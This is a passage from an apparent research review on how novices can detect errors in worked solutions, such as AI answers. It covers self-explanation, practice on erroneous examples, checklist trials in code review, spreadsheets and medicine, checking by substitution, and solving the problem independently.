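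This average covers comprehension, inference, recall, problem solving and transfer (applying what one has learned to a new kind of task), along with mixed and other outcomes. There is no separate category for detecting errors. The average is therefore good evidence that self-explanation helps people learn, but it provides very little evidence on whether readers who explain a wrong solution to themselves will notice that it is wrong.

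The benefit also depends on what the comparison group did. It was 0.67 when that group received no extra help, 0.35 when it received ready-made explanations, and 0.30 when it used another study technique. The average benefit was 0.36 for learners studying worked examples, the material closest to an AI's step-by-step answer.

Some of the benefit may come from spending longer on the material. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a review for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht, shows that there was no information for 47 of the comparisons on whether the groups took equally long. The benefit was 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where the self-explainers took longer and 0.41 in the five where the times were equal, but there are too few comparisons to establish a real difference. Bisra also describes an experiment by McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson in which schoolchildren who explained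 solutions learned about as well as those who spent the same amount of time solving extra problems.

The kind of prompt also mattered. Prompts to define or elaborate a concept produced a benefit of 0.87, while prompts about the learner's own planning or performance produced only 0.19, which could have been due to chance. For the tile solution, a concept prompt such as "What is a square foot?" leads more directly to the 144 than "Am I following this?" But whoever writes that prompt has to know already that square feet are the difficulty.

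General prompts, which a reader can use on any text, may work at least as well as prompts specific to a text's content. In a separate online experiment, Bisra had 126 people read short passages. Those given general prompts did better on short-answer questions than those given specific prompts or none, although all the groups recalled about the same amount of the text. The passages were correct, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of prompt is better for finding a faulty step.

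In mathematics, the evidence for lasting benefits is weaker. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) combined the mathematics studies and found small to moderate gains immediately after the lesson, but much more limited evidence of gains in classrooms or after a delay. The immediate gains were larger when learners had help producing good explanations. The Loughborough lecture experiment is more encouraging because its benefit appeared in a real class and lasted nearly three weeks.

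### Practice on solutions that contain mistakes

Practice on wrong solutions, which researchers call erroneous worked examples, seems closer to what a reader of AI answers has to do. How much it resembles error detection depends on what the teacher reveals. If the teacher marks the faulty step, students practise explaining and correcting it but not searching for it. Students who are told only that the solution is wrong do practise searching, but they never have to judge whether it contains an error.

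Melis and Kriesell, in *Effects of Erroneous Examples*, tried the second arrangement with a class of 25 seventh-graders in Germany who had learned about percentages several months earlier. The teacher first worked through an example with the whole class. Half of the students, chosen at random, then solved a problem, while the other half had to find and correct the error in a wrong solution to the same problem. All of them then took a test, followed by a second test later.

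| Average score | Solved the problem | Corrected a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Test beforehand | 86% | 86% |
| Test immediately afterwards | 42% | 68% |
| Later test | 65% | 64% |

The students who had corrected an error did much better on the immediate test, but the difference had disappeared by the later test, mainly because the other group improved while their own scores stayed about the same. With so few students, even the immediate advantage is uncertain. It came almost entirely from the boys, who averaged 90% in the group that had corrected an error and 37% in the other, while the girls scored about the same in both. The tests also had students solve percentage problems themselves, so they didn't directly measure the ability to find errors.

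Melis and Kriesell report, without giving figures, that students without training in finding errors had great difficulty when the solution took a different route from their own. This suggests that untrained students look for errors by matching each line with what they would have written. In the tile problem, someone who would have converted to feet first and multiplied 5 by 10 has no 7,200 in her own working to compare. She can see that 600 is not 50, but matching lines won't show her which step went wrong. Self-explanation doesn't depend on taking the same route, because she asks whether each step follows from the one before it in the solution she is reading.

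Larger studies have found that working with errors doesn't always help people learn. Doherty (2015), in *The Effects of Error Reflection and Perceived Functionality of Errors*, randomly assigned 207 middle-school algebra students to four groups. One group only solved problems, one explained correct examples, one explained the errors in wrong examples, and one studied correct examples but answered questions about errors someone might have made. The students who explained errors learned as much algebra as the others, but no more.

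Prompting learners to explain errors can also hinder some kinds of learning. Heitzmann, Fischer and Fischer (2017), in *Worked examples with errors*, studied 108 student teachers who were learning to diagnose classroom situations from worked examples that contained errors. The students received prompts to explain the errors, feedback that could be adapted to the learner, both, or neither. The prompts improved conceptual knowledge when combined with the feedback. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, however, they hindered practical diagnostic knowledge. The researchers suggest that students who received both may have realised that they lacked basic concepts and concentrated on the conceptual part of the feedback. Practical knowledge probably matters more for detecting errors, so this result is a reason not to assume that explaining errors makes people better at detecting them.

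### Whether wrong solutions start to look right

Some teachers avoid showing errors because they worry that students will remember the wrong method and forget that it was wrong. Memory research partly supports this concern. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), and this can happen even when they know it is false. People also often remember information after forgetting where it came from.

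Hong, Yeo and colleagues (2016), in *Are There Hidden Costs to Teaching Mathematics with Incorrect Examples?*, tested whether this happens with worked solutions. They adapted probability problems from Große and Renkl's *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007) and analysed results from 31 undergraduates. Like the tile solution, the wrong solutions used correct arithmetic but the wrong method. For example, the chance of drawing a king or a heart from a pack of cards is 4/52 plus 13/52, minus 1/52 because the king of hearts is in both groups. A wrong solution of this type would leave out the subtraction.

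Each student studied four correct and four wrong solutions, typing in the intermediate results, and rated each solution from 1 ("definitely incorrect") to 7 ("definitely correct"). They then learned which solutions were correct and had at least 20 seconds to look at each one again. They rated the same solutions afterwards and again a week later, together with eight new ones that had the same structure but different stories.

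| Average rating (1–7) | Before feedback | Soon after feedback | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions they had studied | 5.77 | 6.18 | 6.06 |
| Wrong solutions they had studied | 4.19 | 2.52 | 3.09 |
| Difference, studied solutions | 1.58 | 3.66 | 2.97 |
| Difference, new solutions | – | 1.96 | 2.32 |

Before feedback, the students on average rated the wrong solutions slightly above the midpoint, as more likely right than wrong. Typing in the intermediate results had made them attend to every step, but it couldn't reveal an error when all the arithmetic was right. Feedback lowered their ratings of the wrong solutions considerably. A week later these ratings had risen by about half a point, which fits the teachers' worry, but they were still well below their level before feedback.

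Hong and colleagues found little sign that the wrong methods had affected the students' other work, which makes the worry less serious. The students solved 60% of new problems correctly soon after the feedback and 54% a week later, a decline small enough to be due to chance. They didn't use the wrong methods significantly more often after the delay, and they remained about as good at telling new correct solutions from new wrong ones. Hong and colleagues point out that mathematics differs from the trivia in most memory experiments. A student who understands the correct method can work out again which solutions are wrong, even if she has forgotten the teacher's feedback on each one.

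The ratings of new solutions are also the closest measure in this research of whether practice on wrong solutions improves detection. Any improvement was modest. Soon after the feedback, students rated new correct solutions 1.96 points higher than new wrong ones, compared with 1.58 points for the solutions they had first studied. Hong and colleagues regard these differences as similar and conclude that students remembered the particular examples and did not learn a general way of judging solutions. The feedback may have contributed to this, because it identified the wrong solutions without explaining the errors. In the cargo-bag experiments by Mason and colleagues, hearing the reasons was what reduced people's false alarms.

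The experiment had no group that saw only correct solutions, so it can't show whether studying wrong ones helped or hurt by comparison. Its reassuring result also applies only to people who find out which solutions are wrong. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI may never learn that it's wrong, and meeting the same mistake again could make the wrong method familiar.

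## Checklist trials in software, spreadsheets and medicine

A reader who looks for the reason behind each step has only her own knowledge to draw on. A checklist supplies some of the knowledge she needs as a written list of things to examine or questions to answer while reading. Software companies have long used checklists to inspect code, and surgical teams use them in operating theatres, but in both settings the users already know the work.

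### What a checklist can and cannot supply

At its simplest, a checklist is a reminder. A reader may know that areas and lengths convert differently but not think of it at step 3 of the tile solution, where 7,200 square inches become 600 square feet. The item "check the units" could be enough to remind her. A checklist can also make her go through every step, including the dull ones, if she has to answer an item for each. In a long document, it lets her look for one kind of error at a time.

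A checklist can't supply the knowledge needed to apply its items. Someone who has never converted an area can check the units in step 3, see that inches become feet, and tick the box even if the conversion is wrong.

How much knowledge a reader needs to use a checklist item depends partly on how specific the item is. "Is each step justified?" applies to any solution, but a reader who accepts the division by 12 will answer yes. "Are areas converted with squared units?" nearly reveals the error, but it is useless for a solution about percentages. It could also cause a false alarm if a correct solution converts 60 and 120 inches to 5 and 10 feet before multiplying, because a reader who half understands the item could object to those divisions by 12.

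### Telling programmers what to look for

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's changes before they go into use. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of a checklist from the effect of knowing what to look for. The reviewers were 150 people, most of them working software engineers. They read 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service and contained two planted security flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break.

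The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. The first group only reviewed the code. The second also read a definition of a vulnerability and a note that the researchers were interested in security issues. The third and fourth groups received the same information plus a checklist, with instructions to work through every item. The third group's checklist had 22 questions adapted from a standard security guide, some irrelevant to this code, while the fourth group's had only the seven that applied. Both checklists covered both flaws.

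| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(Braz and colleagues print 61% for the last figure, but it stands for 28 of 41 developers, which is 68%.)

The instruction accounted for nearly all of the improvement, raising detection of the two flaws combined from 12% to 54%. Braz and colleagues say this made developers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds, and the detection rate rose a little more than fourfold. Neither list added a significant benefit, but the groups were too small to rule one out. For MD5, the results are compatible with the short list doing anything from halving the odds of detection to quadrupling them. The researchers scored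 only whether developers found the two flaws, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

The developers' accounts help explain why the lists added so little. Some developers had overlooked things that a checklist item could make them notice. One hadn't seen what the program was writing to the log until he reached the item about logging and went back to look. But among those who had a list and still missed MD5, the most common reason was lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and "estimated" that it was a good choice. An item about the strength of the method can't help someone who believes the method is strong, unless it prompts him to look it up. A few developers did search for more information. A few others read the list only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

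### Students and other inexperienced reviewers

Trials with students contradict one another. *On Empirical Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Adhoc Reading for Code Inspection* (Oladele and Adedayo, 2013) reports the most favourable result for checklists. Its participants were 17 computer science undergraduates in Nigeria whose only experience of inspecting code was a short training session. Each read a 99-line program for matrix arithmetic in which the researchers had planted 15 errors. The eight students with a checklist found an average of 11 errors in 42.5 minutes and raised 3.1 false alarms, while the nine without one found 4 errors in 69 minutes and raised 6.4 false alarms.

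Finding more errors with fewer false alarms would mean that students were better at telling errors from correct work, and did it in less time. There are reasons to doubt that a checklist usually helps this much. Oladele and Adedayo don't state how they divided the students into groups, and they don't print the list. If they wrote it with the planted errors in mind, they may have come close to naming those errors in it. Six of the nine unaided students took exactly 70 minutes, so they may have kept going until a time limit. In 4 of the 17 rows of results, the errors found per minute don't match the errors and minutes in the same row.

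Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading*, found no benefit from checklists when students inspected code through shared software. Unaided students detected about 43% of the defects and those with a checklist about 35%, but the groups didn't differ significantly in detection, effort or false alarms. Braz and colleagues cite two further experiments in which checklists made no significant difference when people inspected written software requirements instead of code.

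In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested a larger group of inexperienced reviewers. They analysed results from 67 professional programmers at a company in India, most of whom didn't regularly review code. Each programmer reviewed one short change to a text editor and two long ones. Some had no guidance, some had an 18-item checklist with at least one relevant item for each defect, and others had a "guided" version of the same checklist. The guided version highlighted one piece of code at a time and showed only the items that applied to it. Programmers had to tick each item before going on.

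The guided version is therefore a direct test of forcing coverage and dividing the work.

| Average share of defects found | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short change (3 defects) | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Long change A (9 defects) | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Long change B (10 defects) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 min | 52 min | 82 min |

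Overall, people using the guided list took half an hour longer than those with no guidance and detected almost no more errors. The list helped only on the short change, which had 31 lines of code and was the task most like a worked solution. Detection there rose from 7.4% to 20%, but the average time also rose from 14 minutes to 25, so some of the gain may be due to reading for longer. The difference was significant in only one of the researchers' two analyses, and only 15 people used the guided list.

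The low scores matter more than the differences between the groups. Even on the short change, at least half of each group found nothing. The programmers may have been tired, since 39 of them had worked more than eight hours before they started. But the checklist group missed nine out of ten defects, even though their checklist had an item relevant to each one.

Other experiments replace the checklist with a scenario for the reader to work through. In usage-based reading, reviewers follow descriptions of what a user does with the program and check that the design would support each action. In *An experimental comparison of usage-based and checklist-based reading*, Thelin and colleagues (2003) found that this method was better than a checklist for detecting the faults that matter most to users. Scenarios don't always work better than checklists, though. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite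 studies on both sides, and Akinola and Osofisan cite one on design diagrams in which readers found 70% of defects with a checklist and 69% when they read from the perspective of a particular role.

For the tile problem, an equivalent might be to have the reader follow one quantity through the solution and say what it measures at each line: 60 inches of width, then 7,200 square inches of floor, then 600 of something. She has to produce an answer at each line, whereas she can tick "units checked" without thinking about the units. That may be why scenarios sometimes do better than checklists, but these trials don't test that explanation on mathematics.

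### Spreadsheets and the limits of looking everywhere

A spreadsheet is more like a worked solution than a program is, because each formula is a step in a calculation and the result sits next to it. Spreadsheet researchers have mostly measured how many errors people find by careful inspection, not how many more they find with a checklist. Their results are still useful here because they show how well checking the whole spreadsheet works without one.

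*Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, reports that individual inspectors find 50% to 60% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet. People in those experiments looked at every formula, so they missed errors in cells they had examined. The same review reports that people working alone find 40% to 60% of the errors in software, and even in proofreading, readers catch only about 70% of misspellings that make another real word, such as "live" for "love".

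People find a similar share of accidental errors, which matters because planted errors might be unusually hard or easy to find. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), each participant inspected one spreadsheet that contained accidental errors, knowing only that it might or might not be correct. In total, they found 54 of 97 errors, or 56%.

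The researchers also ran two programs that scan spreadsheets for suspicious formulas, like an automatic checklist applied to every formula. The programs found almost nothing. Many of the errors were planning mistakes, in which the spreadsheet's author chose the wrong calculation but entered it correctly, so the formula may have contained nothing odd to detect. People also had more trouble finding planning mistakes than slips in carrying out a plan. The tile error is a planning mistake, so checking whether each formula is entered correctly would not catch it.

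Having more inspectors helps. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes group inspection, in which several people check a spreadsheet cell by cell, as the only method with demonstrated success, though this "exhausting and expensive process" catches only about 80% of errors. A person checking an AI's answer rarely has a group to help.

### Lists of diagnoses

Medical researchers have compared general and specific checklists more directly. A general checklist prompts doctors to pause, consider alternatives or watch for common biases, whatever the patient's symptoms, while a specific one lists possible causes of a symptom. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds on 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin.

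Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the students watched a video, chose from 30 tests, and gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it. A control group did only this. A second group also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them, which is a common item on general checklists. A third group had the same instruction plus a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients, and the researchers had told these students that it might be missing.

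| Condition | Right diagnosis | Time per patient | Confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or list | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| List that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List that omitted it | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

The general prompt made little difference, which agrees with the earlier research on general checklists that Kämmer and colleagues cite. Students given this prompt thought of the right diagnosis and wrote it down for 69% of patients, but settled on it for only 53%.

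The specific list helped a great deal when it contained the answer. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than with no list, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Confidence was clearly higher, by about 10 points over the control group after adjusting for case difficulty, even though the students had been told that the list was incomplete. They also spent the longest on these patients. A reader who works through a checklist and finds nothing wrong could easily feel surer of a solution in the same way, even when the list omits its error.

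These students were making their own diagnoses rather than checking someone else's, so a list of possible answers may have helped them in a way that a list of possible errors would not. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, includes four checklist studies. One is closer to inspection because experts used a checklist to verify diagnoses in cardiology, and they became more accurate. A second cardiology study also found an improvement, while a study of a symptom checklist found no difference from usual care. The experts who verified diagnoses could supply any knowledge the checklist items assumed, but a novice can't.

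### A novice with one short solution

These trials involved programs, spreadsheets and patients, so any conclusion about worked mathematical solutions is an extrapolation. Coverage seems the least likely benefit to carry over, because anyone who reads a short solution to the end has looked at every step. The spreadsheet inspectors looked at every cell and still missed almost half of the errors. Dividing the work matters less too, though the guided list's result on the short code change suggests that going through a solution one step at a time may still help.

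The remaining possibility is that a checklist works as a reminder, and its value then depends on whether the reader has forgotten the relevant fact or never knew it. Many adults have learned at some point that a square foot isn't 12 square inches, and a well-chosen item might remind them, as the word "security" reminded the programmers. For someone who never learned it, the item would have to state the fact ("a square foot is 144 square inches"), which would make it closer to a short lesson than a reminder.

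Someone also has to choose the checklist items. The experimenters who wrote the lists for code knew which flaws they had planted, and the medical researchers could put the right diagnosis on the list or leave it off. An AI user doesn't know what kind of error she is looking for, or whether there is one. A teacher who has marked a hundred papers on area can predict the mistakes students make, but AI systems may make different ones. Novices might manage to write a rough list themselves. Braz and colleagues cite a study in which students anticipated likely defects and wrote fairly good checklists for code review. But novices who can write good items may not be able to answer them.

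### A specimen list

A short checklist for one worked solution might contain these items. Each has either no evidence behind it or only evidence from other kinds of tasks.

1. **What kind of mistake would be easy to make in this problem? Look for that first.** This adapts the security instruction from Braz and colleagues, which has the strongest support of anything here. Their developers were told which kind of flaw to look for, however, and whether novices can choose usefully for themselves is untested.
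2. **Take one step at a time and say why it follows from the step before.** The guided checklist did something similar by directing programmers to one piece of code at a time, and it helped on the short change at the cost of extra minutes. As a way of detecting errors in worked solutions, self-explanation is untested.
3. **Does every quantity have the right unit, and do areas convert with squared units?** Kämmer and colleagues found that a specific list helps when it names the right answer, but this item is untested on worked solutions and would do nothing for an error that isn't about units.
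4. **Look up any rule that you are relying on but couldn't explain to someone else.** Some of the developers with a checklist looked up MD5 after reading the item about it. Braz and colleagues didn't measure the effect of looking things up, so this too is untested.
5. **Does the last line answer the question in the problem?** Untested. It takes a few seconds, and it would not catch the tile error, because 600 square feet is an answer to the right question.

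## Checking by substitution and by solving again: analysis and observation

A reader can discover that a solution's answer is wrong without following its steps. She can put the answer back into the problem, or she can solve the problem herself and compare results. Each check should therefore help most with solutions whose steps she can't evaluate, provided she can carry out the check itself.

### Putting the answer back

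Suppose that a solution to the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 goes like this:

1. Multiplying out the bracket gives 3x − 4 = 2x + 5.
2. Taking 2x from both sides gives x − 4 = 5.
3. Adding 4 to both sides gives x = 9.

The worked solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 gives x = 9 because the author forgot to multiply the 4 by 3. A reader who misses this can still substitute 9 into the original equation. The left side is then 3 × 5 = 15 and the right side is 18 + 5 = 23, so 9 is wrong. The correct first line is 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, which leads to x = 17 and makes both sides of the original equation 39.

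The reader can test a value for x using only arithmetic, without the algebra needed to find it. If she makes no slips, her detection rate for equations like this would be 100%, with no false alarms.

She can still spoil the check in two ways. If she puts 9 into the line 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 instead of the original equation, both sides come to 23 and the answer seems right. If she uses the original equation but shares the author's misunderstanding of brackets, she may work out 3(9 − 4) as 27 − 4 and get 23 on both sides again. A check is independent of a solution only if it doesn't rely on the same mistaken rule.

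Substituting into the later lines can also help locate the error. Since 9 fails in the original equation but works in the next line, the step between them must have introduced it, and that is where the error is. A few valid steps also introduce extra values. Squaring both sides of √x = x − 2, for example, produces an equation that both 1 and 4 satisfy, although only 4 satisfies the original. Squaring is valid there, and the mistake would be to keep 1 as a solution.

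Many problems, including the tiled floor problem, have no equation to substitute the answer into. The reader can instead undo a calculation, such as checking a division by multiplying. But this check would not reveal the error in the tile solution, because 600 × 12 does equal 7,200.

A stronger version of the check treats the answer as known and recovers one of the numbers given in the problem. In *Get an A in Math* (2023), researchers tested this method on language models by hiding a number from the question, supplying the proposed answer, and having the model work out the missing number. They did not test people, but a person can do the same. If 200 tiles cover 600 square feet, each tile covers 3 square feet, so its sides are about 21 inches long. The problem gives six inches, so the answer is wrong. However, a reader who believes that a square foot contains 12 square inches could convert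 the 3 square feet to 36 square inches, which is the area of a six-inch tile, and miss the error.

Recovering more of the numbers doesn't necessarily make the check better. The models in *Get an A in Math* recognised correct answers more reliably when they recovered one randomly chosen number than when they recovered every number in turn. Each extra calculation is another chance to make a mistake and reject a correct answer. The comparison used only correct answers, so it doesn't show which version catches more wrong ones.

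### Testing a rule with a few numbers

Some steps in a solution depend on an identity, an equation that is supposed to hold for every value of x. A common mistake is to write (x + 3)² = x² + 9. Substituting x = 1 gives 16 on the left and 10 on the right, which is enough to reject it. The two sides differ by 6x, so they agree only when x is 0.

A few trial numbers will expose most false identities of this sort. An expression such as x² + 9, which adds up multiples of powers of x, is a polynomial, and its highest power is its degree. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d values of x. Subtracting one from the other leaves a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere, and since its degree is also at most d, it can equal zero at no more than d values. If the reader picks a whole number at random from 1 to 100, a false identity of degree 2 has at most a 2 in 100 chance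 of passing.

The same fact lets her confirm a true identity. Both sides of (x + 3)² = x² + 6x + 9 have degree 2, so if they agree at three values of x, they must agree everywhere. Both sides equal 9, 16 and 25 when x is 0, 1 and 2, so she has proved the identity without needing to know how to multiply out the bracket.

The easiest numbers to substitute are often the worst at revealing errors. The false rule x² × x³ = x⁶ (it should be x⁵) holds for both 0 and 1, but substituting 2 gives 32 on the left and 64 on the right. Expressions that aren't polynomials can agree at far more values. For example, √(x²) = x is true for every positive number and false for every negative one, so a reader who tries only positive numbers will miss the error.

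For a claim in words, such as a theorem about all whole numbers, the equivalent check is to look for a counterexample, a single case in which the claim fails. This check can miss an error if the reader tests the wrong claim. The faulty proof from Sommerhoff and colleagues inferred that a³ + 3a² + 2a is divisible by 3 from the sum of its coefficients. Testing the conclusion won't reveal the error, because the conclusion is true for every whole number. Testing the reason reveals it quickly. The coefficients of a² + 2a add up to 3, but when a is 2 the expression equals 8, which is not divisible by 3.

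Komatsu, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Proof validation and modification in secondary school geometry*, distinguish global counterexamples, which refute a whole statement, from local ones, which refute only a step in its proof. They asked 32 ninth-graders in Japan to find local counterexamples to their own proofs that two triangles, drawn across a pair of overlapping circles, had the same shape. The theorem holds wherever the points lie on the circles, but the students' proofs worked only for some positions. The students had to move one point until their proof failed, then say which part was wrong.

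Eighteen of the 32 succeeded. Six drew diagrams that broke the conditions of the problem, for example by extending the wrong line, and five drew a suitable diagram but couldn't correctly say what it invalidated. When the researchers supplied a diagram for which the proof failed, 24 students could name the part that failed, so finding such a diagram seems to have been an obstacle for some.

These students had a good deal of help, since they had just had two lessons on finding such cases and knew that one existed. All but one of the successful students moved the point to the same part of the circle, much as most of the class had done in the previous lesson. A novice with an unfamiliar solution would have to decide for herself what to vary and which cases count.

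### Wrong solutions that pass

Substitution checks an answer only against the equation or problem statement the reader puts it into. Suppose 60 people go on a school trip, with four times as many students as teachers. A solution uses s for students and t for teachers, sets up the equations 4s = t and s + t = 60, and gets 12 students and 48 teachers. These numbers fit both equations, but the first equation is the wrong way round. To catch this, the reader has to put the numbers back into the words of the problem and notice that 12 isn't four times 48.

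Substitution also can't show that a list of answers is complete. Someone who solves x² = 5x by dividing both sides by x gets only x = 5, which passes the check because both sides equal 25. But x = 0 is also a solution, and dividing by x removed it.

A wrong method sometimes gives the right answer. If a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, she correctly gets 1/4. But crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer should be 1/2. A reader who hopes to learn how to simplify fractions therefore needs to test the method on other numbers, although one who only wants the value of 16/64 can accept the first solution.

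Finally, some arguments have no answer to substitute back into the problem. For example, a proof that there are infinitely many primes ends in a true statement, but listing primes cannot show whether the proof is sound.

### How often students check

Students seldom check answers unprompted, even when they have the skills. *Upper-division student difficulties with Separation of Variables* (2015) examined exam solutions by 234 advanced physics undergraduates, and only two showed a spontaneous check of the result. In 154 of the solutions, the student could have substituted the answer back into the equation it had to satisfy. This would have exposed an error in 30 of them, but only one student visibly did it.

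Others may have checked without writing anything down. However, only two of seven students who solved a problem in an interview checked their results without a prompt. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) analysed another set of physics exams, in which 20 of 329 students wrote down a check.

Prompting students to check doesn't ensure that they choose a check strict enough to catch errors. The 2019 study also asked students to show that their answer shrank in proportion to 1/r at large distances r. Of the 55 who responded, 24 did this properly. Another 13 only showed that their answer went to zero when r was infinite, which would also be true of an answer that shrank as 1/r². A further 14 had wrong answers that, because of earlier mistakes, were already exactly proportional to 1/r, as required.

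Students may rarely see anyone check an answer. In *TA-designed vs. research-oriented problem solutions* (2016), new physics teaching assistants compared three model solutions, one of which ended with a check of the answer. Only four noticed the check, and none had included one in the solutions they had written for their own students.

None of these studies compared how many wrong solutions novices caught with and without an instruction to substitute the answer back. The closest experiments taught students in Grades 8 and 9 to turn sentences into equations, and gave some of them a method for checking the result. At first, students did worse with the checking method. After longer practice, those who knew little mathematics did better with it than without it, while those who knew more still did worse. A checking method may be one more thing to learn at the start, and unnecessary work for students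 who already write the equations correctly. The students were learning to write equations, so the experiments don't show whether they would have caught errors in someone else's. But the results give a reason to doubt that telling novices once to check, without practice, would help them.

### Solving the problem independently

When substitution isn't possible, the reader can solve the problem herself and compare answers. How much she learns from the comparison depends on how often she gets the right answer and how often she makes the same mistake as the solution. The invented readers below each check 100 solutions, 5 of which are wrong, and object whenever their answer is different.

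| Solves the problem correctly | Repeats the mistake in a wrong solution | Errors caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 4.85 | 4.75 |
| 60% | 10% | 4.5 | 38 |
| 60% | 30% | 3.5 | 38 |

The strong solver is right about half the time when she objects. The weaker ones also catch most of the errors, but roughly nine in ten of their objections are false alarms, because when their answer differs from the solution's, the mistake is usually their own. Agreement is more useful to them, but only if they tend to make different mistakes from the author. If half of the solutions were wrong, an answer that matched the middle reader's would be right 86% of the time, and one that matched the last reader's would be right 67% of the time.

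A novice who solves the problem again is likely to repeat the mistake in the worked solution, because many errors come from common misunderstandings. If she thinks a square foot contains 12 square inches, she will also get 600 square feet for the tile problem and become more confident in the wrong answer. She is even more likely to repeat the mistake if she reads the solution first, because she will already have the division by 12 in mind. If she solves the problem before reading, at least any mistake she shares with the solution is one she would have made anyway.

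Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, observed both ways of working. They asked 16 students at a selective high school in Shanghai to think aloud while looking for the errors in three solutions. Eight had high ability, including six who had won prizes in a national mathematics competition, and the other eight had average ability for the school.

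| Wrong solution | Average students who located the error (of 8) | High-ability students (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A "proof" that 5 is greater than 16 | 2 | 8 |
| The possible values of an unknown constant | 5 | 8 |
| The smallest value of an expression | 5 | 8 |

(The average scores printed in the paper don't match these counts, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

All the students knew that 5 isn't greater than 16, yet six of the eight average students couldn't find why the proof failed. A reader whose substitution check has failed likewise knows that there is an error but not where it is. The proof relies on the rule that if a > b and c > d, then ac > bd. Trying numbers would have shown that the rule is false, provided that the students had included negative ones. For example, −1 is greater than −2 and 3 is greater than 1, but −3 is less than −2.

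The third problem asked for the smallest value of 1/x + 2/y when x and y are positive and add up to 1. The solution combined two inequalities to get a minimum of about 5.66. One becomes an equality only when x = y and the other only when y = 2x, so the expression never reaches 5.66. The true minimum is about 5.83.

One high-ability student skipped the given solution and solved the problem himself using a different inequality. He saw that the given answer was wrong, went back to find out why, and spotted the conflicting conditions, all in 75 seconds. One average student read the solution line by line and checked the calculations. He said something felt "strange", checked the calculations again, and accepted the solution after nearly six minutes. Trying values of x and y would have given him only a hint, because he would never have found a result as low as 5.66 but couldn't have been sure that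 he had tried the right values.

The two students fit a broader pattern. When reading alone didn't reveal the error, high-ability students usually wrote their own solution and compared it with the given one. Three of them wrote their own before considering the given solution. Average students mostly reread the text. One who found none of the errors said that a wrong solution comes to seem "quite right" when she thinks about it for a while. She would have preferred to see a correct solution first.

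This doesn't show that solving first made the high-ability students more successful. They also knew more mathematics, which could explain both why they tried their own solutions and why they found the errors. Only two of the eight average students wrote a correct solution to the third problem, so telling the others to begin by solving it might not have helped. Similarly, all the students Selden and Selden interviewed tried to prove the theorem first, but only the two who succeeded spotted the proof of the converse. To separate the effects of strategy and ability, researchers would have to randomly assign similar students to solve first or read first. Luo and colleagues also scored only wrong solutions, so they couldn't calculate a false alarm rate.

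### When the reader's answer disagrees

Solving first can also lead a reader to reject a correct solution. *Selecting the Correct Solution to a Physics Problem When Given Several Possibilities* (Richards, 2010) recorded 21 university students thinking aloud about four mechanics problems, each with one correct solution and two wrong ones. In one problem, two pucks slide the same distance in the same time. One thread pulls the first puck by its centre, and another unwinds from the edge of the second, making it spin. The threads pull equally hard, because the spin does not change the force needed to move the puck's centre.

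Participants often rejected the correct solution because it ignored the spin. Four of the 15 undergraduates judged solutions by whether they matched an answer the students already believed. One thought the forces were equal and so favoured the correct solution, but another was sure the spinning puck needed more force and dismissed a solution for that reason.

Another problem asked whether a lump of clay or a rubber ball would be better to throw at a door to close it. The ball is better because it bounces back and so gives the door a bigger push. One participant solved the problem himself and chose the clay. He then rejected the correct solution because it used angular momentum, which he remembered not needing when he had done the problem before. More than half of the participants chose a wrong solution based on energy.

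Five participants mostly restated and judged the given solutions, as if marking homework, instead of working out their own answers. The other 16 did more planning and comparing. Richards identified the five by how they worked, so the grouping doesn't show which approach was more successful. He also noticed that participants tended to discuss differences between the three solutions, such as which physical principle each one used. A reader who has her own solution could likewise use its differences from the given one to decide which steps to examine. In the puck problem, though, two of the three solutions took account of the spin, which may have made the correct one look wrong for leaving it out.

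A reader whose answer differs from the given one still has to decide which to believe. McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013), in *What to Trust*, asked 111 calculus students at four American high schools to imagine that a graphing calculator had contradicted an answer they had worked out by hand. Sixty said they would trust the calculator, 39 said they would trust their own work, and 12 didn't choose. Those who trusted the calculator thought they had probably made a careless error on paper, while those who trusted themselves thought they had probably pressed the wrong key. Their choices weren't associated with how their teachers rated their ability.

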